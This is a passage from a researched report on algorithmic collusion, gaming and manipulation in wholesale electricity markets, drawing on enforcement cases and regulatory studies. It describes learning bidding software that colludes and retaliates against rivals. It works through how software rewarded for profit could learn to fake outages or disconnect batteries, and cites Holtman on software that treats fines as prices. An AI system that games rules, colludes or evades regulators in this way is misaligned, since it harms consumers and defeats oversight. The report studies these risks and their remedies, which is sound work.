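|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a forced undercut | All three rivals cut their bids, then returned | Two rivals cut their bids, one barely reacted | No clear response |
| With little memory and a low γ | Retaliation disappeared | Retaliation disappeared | Still no retaliation |
| When all pursued immediate profit | Early gains, then profits generally below the learned level | Early gains, then lower profits for all four | No such pattern |

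Collusion did not appear in the medium-demand case, even though prices were above the competitive level. The generator that undercut its rivals kept its gain. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high price to line limits, which leave some generators with little local competition.

In the second test, the researchers expected bidders without memory or patience to bid more competitively, but bids did not fall consistently. They still counted the test as evidence of collusion in the two low-demand cases because the retaliation had disappeared. The result is reasonable evidence about retaliation, but it also means that market power may explain a good part of the high price in those cases, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge.

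The researchers deliberately picked the most suspicious markets, so two cases out of three is not an estimate of how common collusion would be. The study also shares a limitation with Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues' work, in that the critics could use information that real competitors would keep private. Demand and costs never changed within a case, so only a rival's behaviour could move the price. On a real grid, wind would also move the price, making undercutting harder to recognise.

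### Simulated batteries and two possible remedies

In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, Abada and Lambin looked for ways to keep learning bidders from raising prices together. They simulated a few companies, each running batteries for many households. The companies used Q-learning software whose only input was past market prices, and they consistently earned profits above the competitive level.

Abada and Lambin first added another player, possibly a regulator, that acted to raise overall welfare or reduce the excess profits, but this made little difference. They had more success when each small battery had its own algorithm, rather than one algorithm running a whole fleet. They also got promising results from a participant, such as the grid operator, that traded while the algorithms were learning and taught them to avoid collusion. They concede that either remedy may be hard to implement. The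 second also would not affect any firm that trained its software on a private simulator.

Later papers disagree about what these batteries had learned. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), a paper on financial trading, describes the battery study as evidence that learning agents punish a rival that deviates. *Learning to Charge More* says that Abada and Lambin's 2023 journal article attributes the apparent collusion to imperfect exploration, which would make it closer to naive collusion. The financial paper also reports a later finding that more sophisticated algorithms did not collude, and that authorities therefore need to worry only about unsophisticated ones. That conclusion looks too strong given the Danish experiment, in which bidders did retaliate using TD3, a considerably more sophisticated algorithm than basic Q-learning.

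### The Australian warning and the reply

*Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* is staff research from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the rules of the National Electricity Market (NEM). The commission published it in September 2025. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that it had been completed more than a year earlier. The paper bases its case on the structure of the market and on examples from elsewhere, and does not test for collusion in the NEM.

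Some of the conditions that help bidders raise prices existed before AI bidding. Electricity is interchangeable, demand barely responds to price, and new plants are expensive and can take more than three years to connect. The ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80% of the market's electricity in 2023. Full power lines can also give a plant market power in its own region for short periods.

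Five-minute settlement raised the number of times sellers meet each day from 48 to 288. The system operator publishes detailed network data with every five-minute forecast, and commercial software can use it to work out competitors' expected output for the rest of the day. Firms can also pay to test bids on an offline copy of the dispatch system. In terms of the two-seller game, these conditions let a seller detect an undercut more easily and respond sooner.

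AEMC staff worry most about small changes in bids. In their illustration, generators withhold 10% of the quantity in their seven cheapest price bands, which raises the price for everyone. Each generator risks only a little of its output if the others do not follow. The staff also cite evidence from real petrol prices in Germany. After petrol stations there adopted pricing algorithms, average margins rose by 9%, and by 29% where only two stations competed.

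Selling power in advance at a fixed price reduces a generator's incentive to raise market prices. A generator that has sold 80 of its 100 MW this way gains from a higher market price on only the other 20 MW. But AEMC staff expect this protection to weaken over time, because persistently high prices would raise the price of new contracts. They also argue that paying every seller the same clearing price makes collusion less attractive than paying each its own bid. Economists dispute this, since uniform pricing can also weaken the incentive to undercut. A plant that already sells everything at a price set by a rival's high offer has nothing to gain from a lower bid.

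The staff had three main proposals:

- Publish only the information that bidders need to bid efficiently, and avoid revealing competitors' pricing strategies or their ability to store or generate electricity. The operator could delay the release of past bids, for example, or publish only the network limits that are currently binding.
- Make it cheaper and quicker for new plants to enter, and relieve the bottlenecks that create local market power.
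- Help consumers respond to prices, including through home batteries, so that a higher price loses sales.

They rejected a general ban on algorithms because of the benefits, and recommended a working group with the competition authority and the AER.

*Bidding algorithms* replies that the warning overlooks how the software has helped competition. Because bidding software replaces a team of traders, a company with a single battery can compete with the large generators. The post also argues that collusion would probably not last, because owners set their own constraints, their aims differ with their contracts and other plants, and a battery could profit by departing from the collusive bidding. It adds that a vendor that facilitated collusion would take a legal risk for a small benefit to its clients. The post still supports further investigation.

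More independent owners should make collusion harder, as the rising threshold for γ shows, and the AER's finding that competition improved on average in 2025 fits this argument. But new batteries don't always add new competitors, because the established companies own or control many of them, according to RenewEconomy. Independent owners may also use the same software, and the evidence from real bids is most useful on this question.

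### What real battery bids show

Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, examined NEM batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. He matched 42 of 52 batteries to 11 bidding systems. Two of these, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two thirds of the matched capacity.

The study covers a change in July 2025, when the system operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held, along with the previous day's figures for individual batteries. AEMC staff had advised against revealing this kind of information. After the change, the correlation in rebid timing between batteries in the same region rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for those with the same vendor and stayed around 0.04 for those with different vendors. The disclosure also seems to have helped owners use their batteries better. Eschenbaum found an alternative energy bid worth at least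 $1 more to the owner in 21.7% of the cases he sampled before the change and 8.8% of those after it. Withholding information therefore has a drawback that the staff proposal has to take into account.

Correlated bids could just reflect a shared forecast, so Eschenbaum tested whose profits the bids served. He took a battery with capacity priced just above the market during the evening peak, moved 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant offer down to the clearing price, and recalculated the market with a replica of the dispatch system. This showed how much more the owner would have earned, after allowing for the future value of the stored energy, and how much the lower price would have cost other owners using the same vendor. A bid is consistent with a given λ if

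owner's gain + λ × change in profit for the vendor's other clients ≤ 0

λ is the weight the software gives to the profits of the vendor's other clients when it bids for a battery's owner. At 0 it ignores those profits, and at 1 it counts them as much as the owner's. If a lower bid would earn the owner $100 but cost those clients $150, the software's failure to make it is consistent with any λ of at least 2/3, but not with a λ of 0.

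The test used 49,481 altered bids from 19 batteries. Where the vendor controlled roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity near the clearing price, the best estimate of λ was at least 0.75 and mostly 1. Below 30%, there was no sign of the effect. In 500 comparisons, groups of similar batteries with different vendors never explained the bids as well as groups that shared a vendor, so the effect did not arise merely because all batteries lose when the price falls. Eschenbaum estimates that it costs consumers $5.5 million a year. This is modest compared with the average 2024 revenue of a single 100 MW battery, which *Bidding algorithms* puts at $15 million, but the cost could grow with the battery fleet.

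Eschenbaum inferred the result from bids without inspecting the software, and a cost or contract he could not observe might explain some of the restraint. He calculated how large a hidden cost would have to be to explain it and found that size implausible in most cases. He concludes that this holds throughout the range, but for Mosaic at a 30% to 40% share, a cost of $8 per MWh would be enough, which is below his own benchmark of $11.

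The study weakens part of the reply to AEMC because concentration among battery vendors in Queensland and Victoria was more than twice as high as among battery owners, so new owners do not necessarily bring new bidding strategies. Eschenbaum also thinks owners rarely override the software, while the blog post stresses their control, but neither provides data on overrides. His study gives little support to AEMC's fear that independent learners could discover how to collude. Fluence says Mosaic calculates its bids with an optimiser, and the effect Eschenbaum found is associated with the vendor, with no sign of retaliation between rivals. No comparable study has shown learning bidders colluding in a real electricity market.

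### Competition law without an agreement

Cartel laws prohibit agreements between competitors, but two learning bidders that see only public prices and retaliate against each other may produce the same price as a cartel without any agreement. AEMC staff cite legal research by Chan (2021), who argues that Australian law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the NEM. Courts have not tested whether the bans on cartels, concerted practices or misuse of market power would apply. Chan proposed that generators tell the competition authority which algorithms they use, and that the law cover firms that knew of the collusive effect and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. AEMC staff doubt that firms could easily tell which software changes to report.

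The US Department of Justice has concentrated on software that several competitors share. Daniel Glad, head of the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, explained the approach in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of 14 May 2026. Lawyers call the arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the vendor as the hub and its clients as the spokes. For Glad, the decisive element is the rim, an agreement among the clients themselves. In his account, criminal charges are possible if the clients understood that the software would use their confidential data to set competitors' prices and took part on that basis. He said intent lies in the human decision to contribute to the system and rely on it, regardless of who wrote the code, and he applied the same reasoning to prices generated by language models.

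Courts have disagreed about what plaintiffs must show. In December 2024, a Seattle court let a price-fixing claim over Yardi Systems' software proceed. Two other courts dismissed cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. In a civil settlement of November 2025, RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, accepted a court-appointed monitor and agreed to use only rental data at least 12 months old. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that in March 2025 the US Justice Department argued that competitors' joint use of a pricing algorithm could be illegal in itself, even if they did not always use it in the same way.

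Glad said that he was not announcing a charging theory, and courts have yet to test criminal law on pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*. In an update for energy companies on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown sees the greatest risk in platforms that pool competitors' generation costs, fuel prices or available capacity.

Eschenbaum's findings would not settle such a case, because investigators cannot tell from bids what the battery owners knew or whether the vendor combined their confidential data. They might find out from contracts, software logs and internal messages. But if two bidders learn independently and use only public prices, even complete records might show no agreement.

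## When is a profitable bid unethical or unlawful?

Collusion without an agreement and some other profitable bids cost consumers money but may still be lawful. Four kinds of conduct can make a bid profitable: hard competition, lawful use of market power, gaming that no specific rule forbids, and market manipulation, which the law prohibits because it deceives market participants or distorts prices.

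The battery owner who displaced the gas plant with an offer of $100 was competing hard. Buyers paid less and received all the electricity they paid for.

The coal plant owner who priced 50 MW at $300 to push up the clearing price was using market power. In Australia, such an offer is generally lawful if it is below the price cap and the owner intends to honor it. Most American system operators test for market power and can replace a high offer with one based on the plant's costs, so the owner may break no rule but still make no extra profit. The EU is stricter because its agency for energy regulators, ACER, treats withholding available capacity to raise the price as possible manipulation.

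The gas plant's owner was gaming the market by selling power day-ahead just to buy it back more cheaply in redispatch, because the owner profited without delivering anything. If the market's rules do not mention this strategy, it is lawful unless a general ban on manipulation covers it.

Suppose a battery owner manipulates the market by offering 100 MW at $100 for 7 pm while planning to raise the price shortly beforehand. The offer stays in place all afternoon, so the owners of slow-starting gas plants expect ample supply that evening and decide not to start them. At 6.55 pm the battery owner raises the price to $5,000. An honest owner might make the same rebid because a coal unit had just failed, so whether the rebid is manipulative depends on what the owner planned and knew.

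### Three legal tests

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most wholesale electricity markets and enforces an anti-manipulation rule adopted in 2006. To prove a violation, FERC must show fraudulent conduct, a guilty state of mind (scienter), and a connection to a transaction it regulates. Recklessness meets FERC's state-of-mind requirement, as do knowledge and intent. FERC also defines fraud broadly, to include actions intended to defeat a well-functioning market. A trader can commit fraud in this sense without breaking any clause of a tariff, the system operator's FERC-approved rulebook.

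The EU's regulation on wholesale energy market integrity and transparency (REMIT) puts more weight on effects. It prohibits trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also prohibits trades that hold the price at an artificial level, unless the trader can show that they had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. REMIT requires intention for an attempt to manipulate, but not for a breach of the ban on misleading signals. However, national law sets the penalties and may require fault before a regulator can impose one.

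Australia's National Electricity Rules ban false or misleading offers and rebids. An offer counts as a statement that the owner will not change it unless conditions change. That statement is false if the owner did not genuinely intend to honour the offer or had no reasonable basis for making it. This rule replaced a duty to bid in good faith after the AER lost a 2011 court case over rebids by the generator Stanwell.

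| | What the regulator must show | Applied to the 7 pm offer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fraud or deceit, with intent, knowledge or recklessness | The owner used the cheap offer to deceive rivals, and knew it or was reckless |
| European Union | A false or misleading signal, or the likelihood of one | The offer misled rivals about supply, whatever the owner intended |
| Australia | No genuine intention to honour the offer, or no reasonable basis for it | The owner planned to withdraw the offer all along |

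### Powhatan and the loophole defence

Traders who said they had merely used a loophole openly challenged the American test. In 2010 Houlian Chen traded in PJM, the market that runs from Illinois to North Carolina. He traded for his own funds and for Powhatan Energy Fund, which the brothers Richard and Kevin Gates had founded with a partner. For every megawatt he traded for his fund HEEP, he traded 20 for Powhatan.

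Chen used Up-To Congestion trades, which are bets on the price gap between two places. The trader pays the day-ahead gap and receives the real-time gap. If the day-ahead gap is $5 per MWh and the real-time gap is $8, the trader earns $3 per MWh. Such trades can be useful because they bring day-ahead prices closer to real-time prices.

Chen placed the same trade in both directions at once, so the gain on one always equaled the loss on the other. But PJM required traders to reserve transmission for these trades, and everyone who paid for transmission received a share of a rebate. As S&P Global explains, PJM paid the rebate when it had collected too much for energy lost in power lines.

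Suppose the rebate for a day is $100,000 and other customers have reserved 90,000 MWh, so they receive about $1.11 per MWh. A trader now adds 5,000 MWh in each direction. With 100,000 MWh reserved, the rebate falls to $1.00 per MWh, and the trader collects $10,000. If the reservations and fees cost $0.60 per MWh, the trader spends $6,000 and keeps $4,000 without taking any price risk. The other customers receive $10,000 less than before, although their use of the grid has not changed.

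FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015) found that Chen and the funds had placed offsetting pairs of trades between 1 June and 3 August 2010 solely to collect the rebate. The traders replied that PJM's rules permitted the trades and that they had made no false statements and concealed nothing. FERC rejected both arguments. It found that Chen had deceived PJM by submitting each half of a pair as a separate bid, which made it look like an ordinary bet on prices. It also classed the pairs as wash trades, meaning trades arranged in advance to cancel out, and said everyone in the market had notice that wash trades were fraudulent. It based its finding of intent on emails and testimony showing that the traders understood what the product was for and knew that other customers would receive less.

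FERC assessed $29.8 million in penalties and ordered the return of $4.7 million in profits. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Office of Enforcement* page, a PJM analysis put the cost at $100,000 or more for each of over 20 companies, and above $1 million each for Exelon, AEP and Dominion. The Gates brothers said they would make FERC go to federal court to collect the money.

The litigation lasted almost eight more years, much of it about whether FERC had sued too late. Chen and his funds settled in October 2021 for $600,000, less than half of the $1.25 million in profits that FERC had ordered them to return. They paid no penalty and made no admission. Mondaq's *Powhatan Update* adds that Chen accepted a two-year trading ban and agreed to testify against Powhatan. Powhatan filed for bankruptcy in February 2022. In March 2023 a federal court in Virginia entered a default judgment for the full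 $16.8 million penalty and $3.5 million in profits, but FERC had agreed to collect only through its bankruptcy claim, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *FERC v. Powhatan Energy Fund, LLC Saga Ends With Default Judgment*.

FERC therefore won a judgment, but the loophole defence never went to trial. The judgment is weak support for the idea that exploiting a permitted trade is fraud, because by then nobody was contesting the claim.

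### May a bidder use any rule as written?

The traders have a serious argument. Sellers in a market are supposed to pursue profit within published rules, and those rules set out what each kind of trade will pay. PJM chose to require transmission reservations and to attach a rebate to them. A trader who has to guess the purpose behind each clause can't be sure which profitable trades are safe, and a wrong guess may cost millions. If regulators can punish conduct that no clause forbids, they also have less reason to write clear rules.

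Restraint by one trader may also achieve little. If Chen had declined the trades, another trader could have collected the same rebate, leaving PJM's other customers no better off. Only the rule-maker can close the gap for everyone, and exploiting it openly might even get it fixed sooner, since large unexplained payments attract attention. On this view, a firm that makes its software follow every written rule has met its obligations, because a programmer cannot check bids against purposes that nobody wrote down.

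The opposing argument is that consumers pay for reserve and capacity so that plants will respond when the grid needs them. If a seller takes the money without providing the service, consumers pay for something they don't receive and the system operator overestimates what is available. If enough sellers do this, the operator may discover the shortfall during an emergency.

In April 2026, FERC ordered a group of companies known as American Efficient to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty. The companies had sold energy-efficiency projects as capacity, but FERC found that the projects did not reduce energy use. National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026) quotes FERC's description of a "money-for-nothing scheme". The penalty is still pending, and FERC leaves it out of its totals.

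Defenders of this position also doubt that rule-makers can keep up with traders. Changing a market rule requires consultation and approval, while Chen's paired trades ran for only two months before PJM referred them to FERC. Software that tests thousands of bids could leave rule-makers further behind. The argument that somebody else would have taken the money also excuses almost anything if every trader makes it.

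One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the trade would make sense without the extra payment, and whether the seller provides what the payment is for. Without the payment, Chen's paired trades would have lost their transaction costs every time, and the gas plant's day-ahead sale would also have lost money. The second question is needed because wind farms that receive a subsidy for each MWh sometimes offer below zero, which they would not do without the subsidy. Few people call this gaming, because the wind farms deliver the electricity that the subsidy was meant to buy.

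By this standard, the case for using rules as written is strongest for high offers. A coal plant owner who asks $300 may be charging far too much, but buyers can see the offer and receive the energy if they pay. The case is weaker for Chen's trades, which gave the market nothing. A seller who reports a fault that does not exist cannot use this argument at all, because no market rule permits a false report.

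### Terra-Gen's batteries

On 7 April 2026, FERC settled a case that involved false reports. Terra-Gen, a renewable energy company, owned a 58 MW wind facility and a 65 MW battery system in Kern County, California. It sold the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) a reserve product called regulation down. A battery with a regulation-down award must let CAISO control it remotely and take power from the grid when CAISO signals. The owner pays the real-time price for that power.

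FERC's enforcement staff found that Terra-Gen claimed outages without a legitimate basis or disconnected the batteries from CAISO's remote control when real-time prices were high. The company paid charges for failing to respond, but these were less than it would have paid for the power. Utility Dive reports that Terra-Gen did not use either tactic when CAISO wanted the batteries to sell. The scheme brought in $681,007 over 262 hours between July 2020 and April 2022, or about $2,600 an hour.

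The evidence of intent came largely from emails, which the law firm McGuireWoods quotes in *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators’ Failure to Provide Value*. In one, the company's vice president of origination allegedly wrote that if CAISO called on the battery at a high price, "we will leave the market, resulting in only a small portion of lost revenue."

In mid-2022, CAISO's market monitor contacted Terra-Gen about the missed awards. At the time, an earlier settlement required the company to report to FERC and disclose known violations. The vice president allegedly told colleagues, including senior executives, that "we did violate the tariff", but the company's September 2022 report left this out. FERC's staff also found a later, amended report misleading.

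Terra-Gen paid a $4.95 million penalty, returned the $681,007 with interest, and fired the vice president. It admitted breaking the tariff and the duty of candour, which forbids misleading the regulator. It neither admitted nor denied manipulation, so the settlement does not establish that the conduct was fraud.

FERC approved another settlement the following day, and comparing the two shows how much deliberate conduct can affect the penalty. MPH Rockaway, the owner of two gas-fired units in New York, had modified one of them in a way that cut the other's output by 2.7 MW when both ran on gas. It did not report the reduction and was paid for capacity and reserve that it could not provide. The overpayment was $626,642, close to Terra-Gen's gain. MPH Rockaway's penalty was $185,000, about 0.3 times the overpayment, while Terra-Gen's was about 7.3 times its gain. FERC staff had not accused MPH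 Rockaway of manipulation. Terra-Gen's earlier settlement and its misleading reports probably also account for part of the difference.

### Proving intent without the emails

A bidding algorithm could have learned Terra-Gen's strategy from its rewards. Suppose an award pays $500 for an hour, and CAISO signals the battery to absorb 20 MWh that the owner can later resell for $1,700. At a real-time price of P dollars per MWh, following the signal earns 2,200 − 20P dollars. Disconnecting forfeits the $500 and adds a $300 charge, so it loses $300 at any price. Disconnecting is more profitable whenever P is above $125. At $400, following the signal loses $5,800 and disconnecting loses $300.

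Software that observes the price, can disconnect the battery and is rewarded for profit would probably learn a threshold near $125, without anyone having to write an email about leaving the market. An investigator would still have the battery's record, and a one-sided pattern in it can be strong evidence. If real faults were equally likely when CAISO wanted the battery to buy and when CAISO wanted it to sell, the chance that 20 faults would all fall in the buying hours is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

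That calculation would show that the outages were not genuine, but not that anyone knew about them. To prove knowledge, investigators would need to learn who allowed the software to change the battery's status, what the team saw in testing, and what staff did when the missed signals began to appear. An engineer who added the option to escape expensive awards acted with intent, and a manager who noticed the pattern and left the software running acted with knowledge. If nobody looked, FERC could argue recklessness, but it would have to show that the risk was so obvious that ignoring it was culpable. If the firm tested the software carefully and the strategy appeared only in live trading, fraud would be hard to establish for the period before anyone noticed.

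An outside warning may come too late to help. CAISO's monitor contacted Terra-Gen after the conduct covered by the settlement had ended, so the contact is not evidence of what anyone knew during that conduct.

FERC's enforcement staff addressed the use of AI in their annual report of 19 November 2026, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). Staff say that relying on AI is no defence to a charge of manipulation and does not offer "a pathway around the scienter element". They say that how people train and monitor the software will be critical in determining intent. Baker Botts takes this to mean that FERC will attribute manipulative trades to the company, and possibly to individual traders, even if the software chose them. The staff report also recommends compliance practices, such as testing strategies on past data.

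Staff guidance does not change the legal test. Baker Botts notes that unless a company settles, only a federal court can finally decide whether it broke FERC's anti-manipulation rule, and the company can ask for a jury. A jury would still have to find a guilty state of mind. Staff explain in the guidance where they will look for evidence of one, but not what happens if they review the training and monitoring and find only reasonable care.

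Yavar Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that tests of intent fail when nobody can explain why a system acted as it did. He proposed relaxing them as software becomes more autonomous and less transparent. Gina-Gail Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, argued that existing law does too little to deter manipulation by trading algorithms. Both were writing about AI and financial markets more generally, but the same difficulty arises in energy markets. An intent test can favor a firm that never examines its software's strategy, because there is less evidence that the firm knew what the software was doing. Liability for recklessness reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

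If regulators punished firms regardless of fault, a careful operator could face a penalty for a strategy that neither its engineers nor the market monitor had foreseen, and might give up useful automation as a result. Regulators can avoid some of this by separating repayment from punishment. A firm can return money for a service it did not provide, as MPH Rockaway did, without anyone proving fraud, and the regulator can reserve large penalties for people who knew or should have known of the problem.

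The Australian and European tests are easier to apply to behavior that software has learned. Suppose software withdraws its low-priced 7 pm offer on 90% of evenings, whether or not conditions have changed. Even if the owner never planned this, once the pattern appears in the logs, the owner has no reasonable basis for presenting the offer as firm, and the offer misleads rivals. These are inferences from the rules' wording, which a court might read differently.

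### Who objects, and on what grounds

In the Powhatan and Terra-Gen cases, people objected to strategies that other people had devised. PJM began its inquiry after a market participant complained that someone was "trying to game the system", according to Sidley. PJM's market monitor, Joe Bowring, later argued publicly with a Powhatan consultant over whether traders have a duty to police themselves, RTO Insider reports. The alleged Terra-Gen email about violating the tariff recorded a legal judgement after the fact.

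Disagreement about learned strategies is easier to find in theory. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, imagines a company whose reinforcement-learning software deals with customers and maximises profit. A regulator fines the company when mistreated customers complain, so the software learns to treat people well only if they are likely to complain. Some observers may consider it always wrong to treat a fine as a price, while others may accept it if even the worst treatment stays within normal business practice. Holtman thinks that society has to settle this through debate among those affected, and that markets can tolerate some gaming.

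Terra-Gen's figures show what treating a fine as a price would mean for a battery. The strategy gained $681,007, and being caught cost that sum plus $4.95 million. If q is the chance of being caught, the expected profit in dollars is

681,007 − q × 5,631,007

which is positive whenever q is below about 12%. The calculation leaves out interest, legal fees and the vice president's job. Software trained on profit with these penalties included would still learn to disconnect if detection were rare enough, and a larger fine would only lower the threshold.

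Holtman warns that if every company used software like this, competition would push them all towards gaming, even the reluctant ones. An asset operator that is alone in rejecting a profitable strategy may lose business to competitors that use it. Holtman believes most companies would prefer a market that rewards honest dealing, which would give them a reason to support limits on automated gaming.

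Automation can also remove opportunities for staff to object. When a scheme depends on staff reporting false outages, someone could refuse to make each report, but software can forecast the price and disconnect the battery without anyone's cooperation. The people responsible may first learn of the strategy from the market monitor.

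## How do antigaming rules work, and where do they fail?

An antigaming rule is a market rule that removes the profit from a gaming strategy, or limits or prohibits the strategy. Removing the profit works on software as well as on people, because a learning bidder drops bids that become unprofitable, even if it has no representation of the rule. A prohibition affects software only through the people who train and run it.

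### Price limits for sellers with market power

Several American system operators screen offers automatically and overwrite those that look like an abuse of market power. Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets*, describe the test that ISO New England, the system operator for six north-eastern states, applies in its real-time market. It starts by asking whether the market could do without the seller:

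RSI = (market supply − the firm's supply) / (demand + reserves)

If a firm's residual supply index (RSI) is below 1, the firm is pivotal and the operator examines its conduct. The operator compares each offer with the plant's reference level, an estimate of a competitive offer based on the plant's costs, its past accepted offers or past market prices. An offer fails if it exceeds the reference level by more than $100 per MWh or 300%, whichever is less. The operator then checks the failed offer's impact on the market price. If the offer has raised the price by more than $100 or 200%, whichever is less, the operator replaces it with the reference level.

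For example, a pivotal plant with a reference level of $40 can offer up to $140, because the $100 limit is lower than 300% of $40, which is $120. If the next cheapest rival asks $200 and the plant sells 100 MW, an offer of $139 earns the owner $9,900 an hour above cost. An offer of $141 fails both tests, so the operator cuts it to $40 and the owner earns nothing above cost.

A learning bidder should settle by trial and error on a price slightly below the $140 limit, even without knowing the rule, because its reward rises with its offer up to the limit and collapses just above it. Fusar Bassini and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which rational bidders that knew when the screening was active did bid up to the threshold. They also cite two experiments in which human participants manipulated such tests, for example by inflating their own reference levels. If the reference level is a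 simple average of accepted offers and half of those offers were at $139, it rises from $40 to about $90, which raises the limit from $140 to about $190.

New York's system operator sets a tighter limit in congested areas outside New York City. The allowance above the reference level is

0.02 × average price × 8,760 / number of congested hours in the year

The area around the state capital had 187 congested hours in 2018 and an average price of $37.98, which gives an allowance of $35.58. With 1,000 congested hours, the allowance would be $6.65. A seller with more chances to exploit congestion is allowed to add less each time.

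Operators rarely have to replace offers under these tests. That could mean the tests deter sellers, or that the limits are too loose to matter. To find out which, Fusar Bassini and colleagues compared offers from 2019 on either side of the point where screening starts. An hour with an RSI of 0.99 is almost identical to one with an RSI of 1.01, except that the operator screens offers only in the first. If the test deters firms, their highest offers should be lower in the screened hours. For New York, the researchers used congestion instead of the RSI.

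The average drop was about $1 per MWh in both markets, too small to distinguish from no change. In New England, 26 of the 74 bidders analysed changed their highest offers by a statistically significant amount, with a median cut of $4.39. In New York, 17 of 75 did, with a median cut of $8.64. The abstract gives the share as 30–40% in each market, but only New England's is in that range. At the 5% significance level, about four bidders in each market would show a significant change by chance, and at least a quarter of New York's 17 raised their offers when screening began. The evidence of deterrence is therefore weak in New York and moderate in New England, where mostly larger firms responded.

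The study concludes that the limits are probably too loose. Operators set them in the early 2000s, and nobody has tested them against data since. The study cannot establish whether firms abused market power, and it relies on estimated reference levels because the real ones are confidential. Some firms may also not have known when they would be screened.

In a simulation of New England's market in 2019, the researchers then tightened each part of the test in turn.

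| Rule | Hours in which the operator replaces offers | Saving for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Current limits | 0 | None |
| Impact limit of $50 or 150% | 5 | $1.7 million |
| Conduct limit of $50 or 150% | 15 | $9.6 million |
| Current limits, applied to every firm | 32 | $31.4 million |

These savings assume that firms keep making the same offers. In practice, the plant with the $40 reference level would lower its offer from $139 to $89 under the stricter conduct limit. Buyers would still save money, but the operator would have no offer to replace, and a learning bidder could settle just below the new limit.

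Tighter limits also make a wrong reference level more harmful, particularly for batteries. Suppose a battery owner asks $300 at 6 pm because the price is likely to reach $300 at 7 pm. If the operator cuts the offer to $140, the battery discharges an hour too early and has nothing left when the grid needs it more. A gas plant with the same error loses money on each MWh but can still run at 7 pm. Levitt, Newell and colleagues (2026) make this case to PJM in *Market-Based Battery Operations*. They prepared it for two industry groups with an interest in looser limits, but the point is sound, because a battery's main cost is the later sale it gives up, and nobody knows that price yet.

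### Payments that make up a plant's losses

A power plant may need to run for several hours at a low price because the grid will need it later. If its market revenue doesn't cover its costs, the system operator pays the difference, which is called a make-whole payment. Without this payment, owners would have to raise their offers to cover the risk of a loss, or would keep their plants switched off.

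Suppose starting a plant costs $10,000 and running it at its minimum output of 100 MW for eight hours costs $32,000. At a price of $30 per MWh, the plant earns $24,000, and the top-up is $18,000. If the rules let the owner register these costs at twice their true level, as California's did around 2010 to allow for uncertain fuel prices, the top-up becomes $60,000 and the owner makes a profit of $42,000. A lower market price does not reduce that profit, since the top-up grows by the same amount. The profit depends only on the operator switching the plant on, so the owner gains from offering the energy itself at a very low price.

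JPMorgan's energy-trading company reached a settlement with FERC in July 2013 over how it obtained such payments. The agency's investigators described twelve bidding strategies used in California and the Midwest between September 2010 and November 2012, and concluded that they drew premium payments for plants that were usually too expensive to run. In one, traders offered energy at −$30 per MWh, which made California's software select the plants. The company paid a penalty of $285 million and returned $125 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

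California's system operator, CAISO, rewrote its payment rules twice in 2011, while the trading was still going on. Each change blocked one way of collecting make-whole payments, but the conduct covered by the settlement continued in other forms for more than a year. People devised all twelve strategies, but a learning bidder whose reward includes make-whole payments would have the same incentive.

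Batteries created a new version of this problem for CAISO. A battery has no start-up cost, but it can sell energy day-ahead and then be too empty to deliver it. If its owner sells 50 MWh at $60 per MWh and has to buy them back at $200, the owner loses $7,000. In a simplified version of the formula, the top-up is the difference between the buyback price and the owner's own real-time bid, multiplied by the quantity. With a bid of −$150, the owner receives 50 × $350, or $17,500. After a review in 2024, CAISO limited how extreme a bid the calculation can use in such cases. Owners no longer gain from submitting an absurd bid, but they still pay less than the full cost of emptying the battery too soon.

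Changing a formula can also move the problem to another price. German grid operators pay reserve suppliers a capacity price for standing ready and an energy price for what they deliver when called. In 2018 the operators stopped choosing suppliers by capacity price alone and added a weighted share of the energy price. If the weight were 5%, a supplier asking €10 for capacity and €2,000 for energy would score 110. It could improve this to 105 by asking €100 for each, moving its profit from energy to capacity. *Making the most of short-term flexibility in the balancing market* (Poplavskaya, Lago and colleagues, 2021) reports that capacity prices rose sharply after the change while energy prices fell. Both returned to normal soon after Germany dropped the method in mid-2019.

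A similar shift occurred among simulated learning bidders in a model of a European reform that opens the market for balancing energy to suppliers without a capacity contract. The extra competition lowered energy costs, but bidders, now earning less from energy, bid more strategically for capacity. The reform still looked worthwhile, although a regulator who watched only the energy price would have overestimated its benefit.

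### Paying for electricity that people do not use

A system operator can also balance the grid by paying customers to use less. Nobody can meter electricity that a customer didn't use, so the operator compares actual consumption with a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have consumed. A customer can earn more by using less during the paid hour or by raising the baseline beforehand.

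Britain's Demand Flexibility Service began during the 2022 gas crisis and paid households to use less electricity, typically on weekday evenings. In its first winter, according to the trade magazine Utility Week, the baseline for measuring reductions was a household's average use in the same period over the previous ten weekdays, excluding days with another paid event. The operator then adjusted the baseline for the household's use in the three hours before the event. Octopus Energy, the supplier with the largest share of the reductions, paid customers £2.25 per kWh in test events, Utility Week reports.

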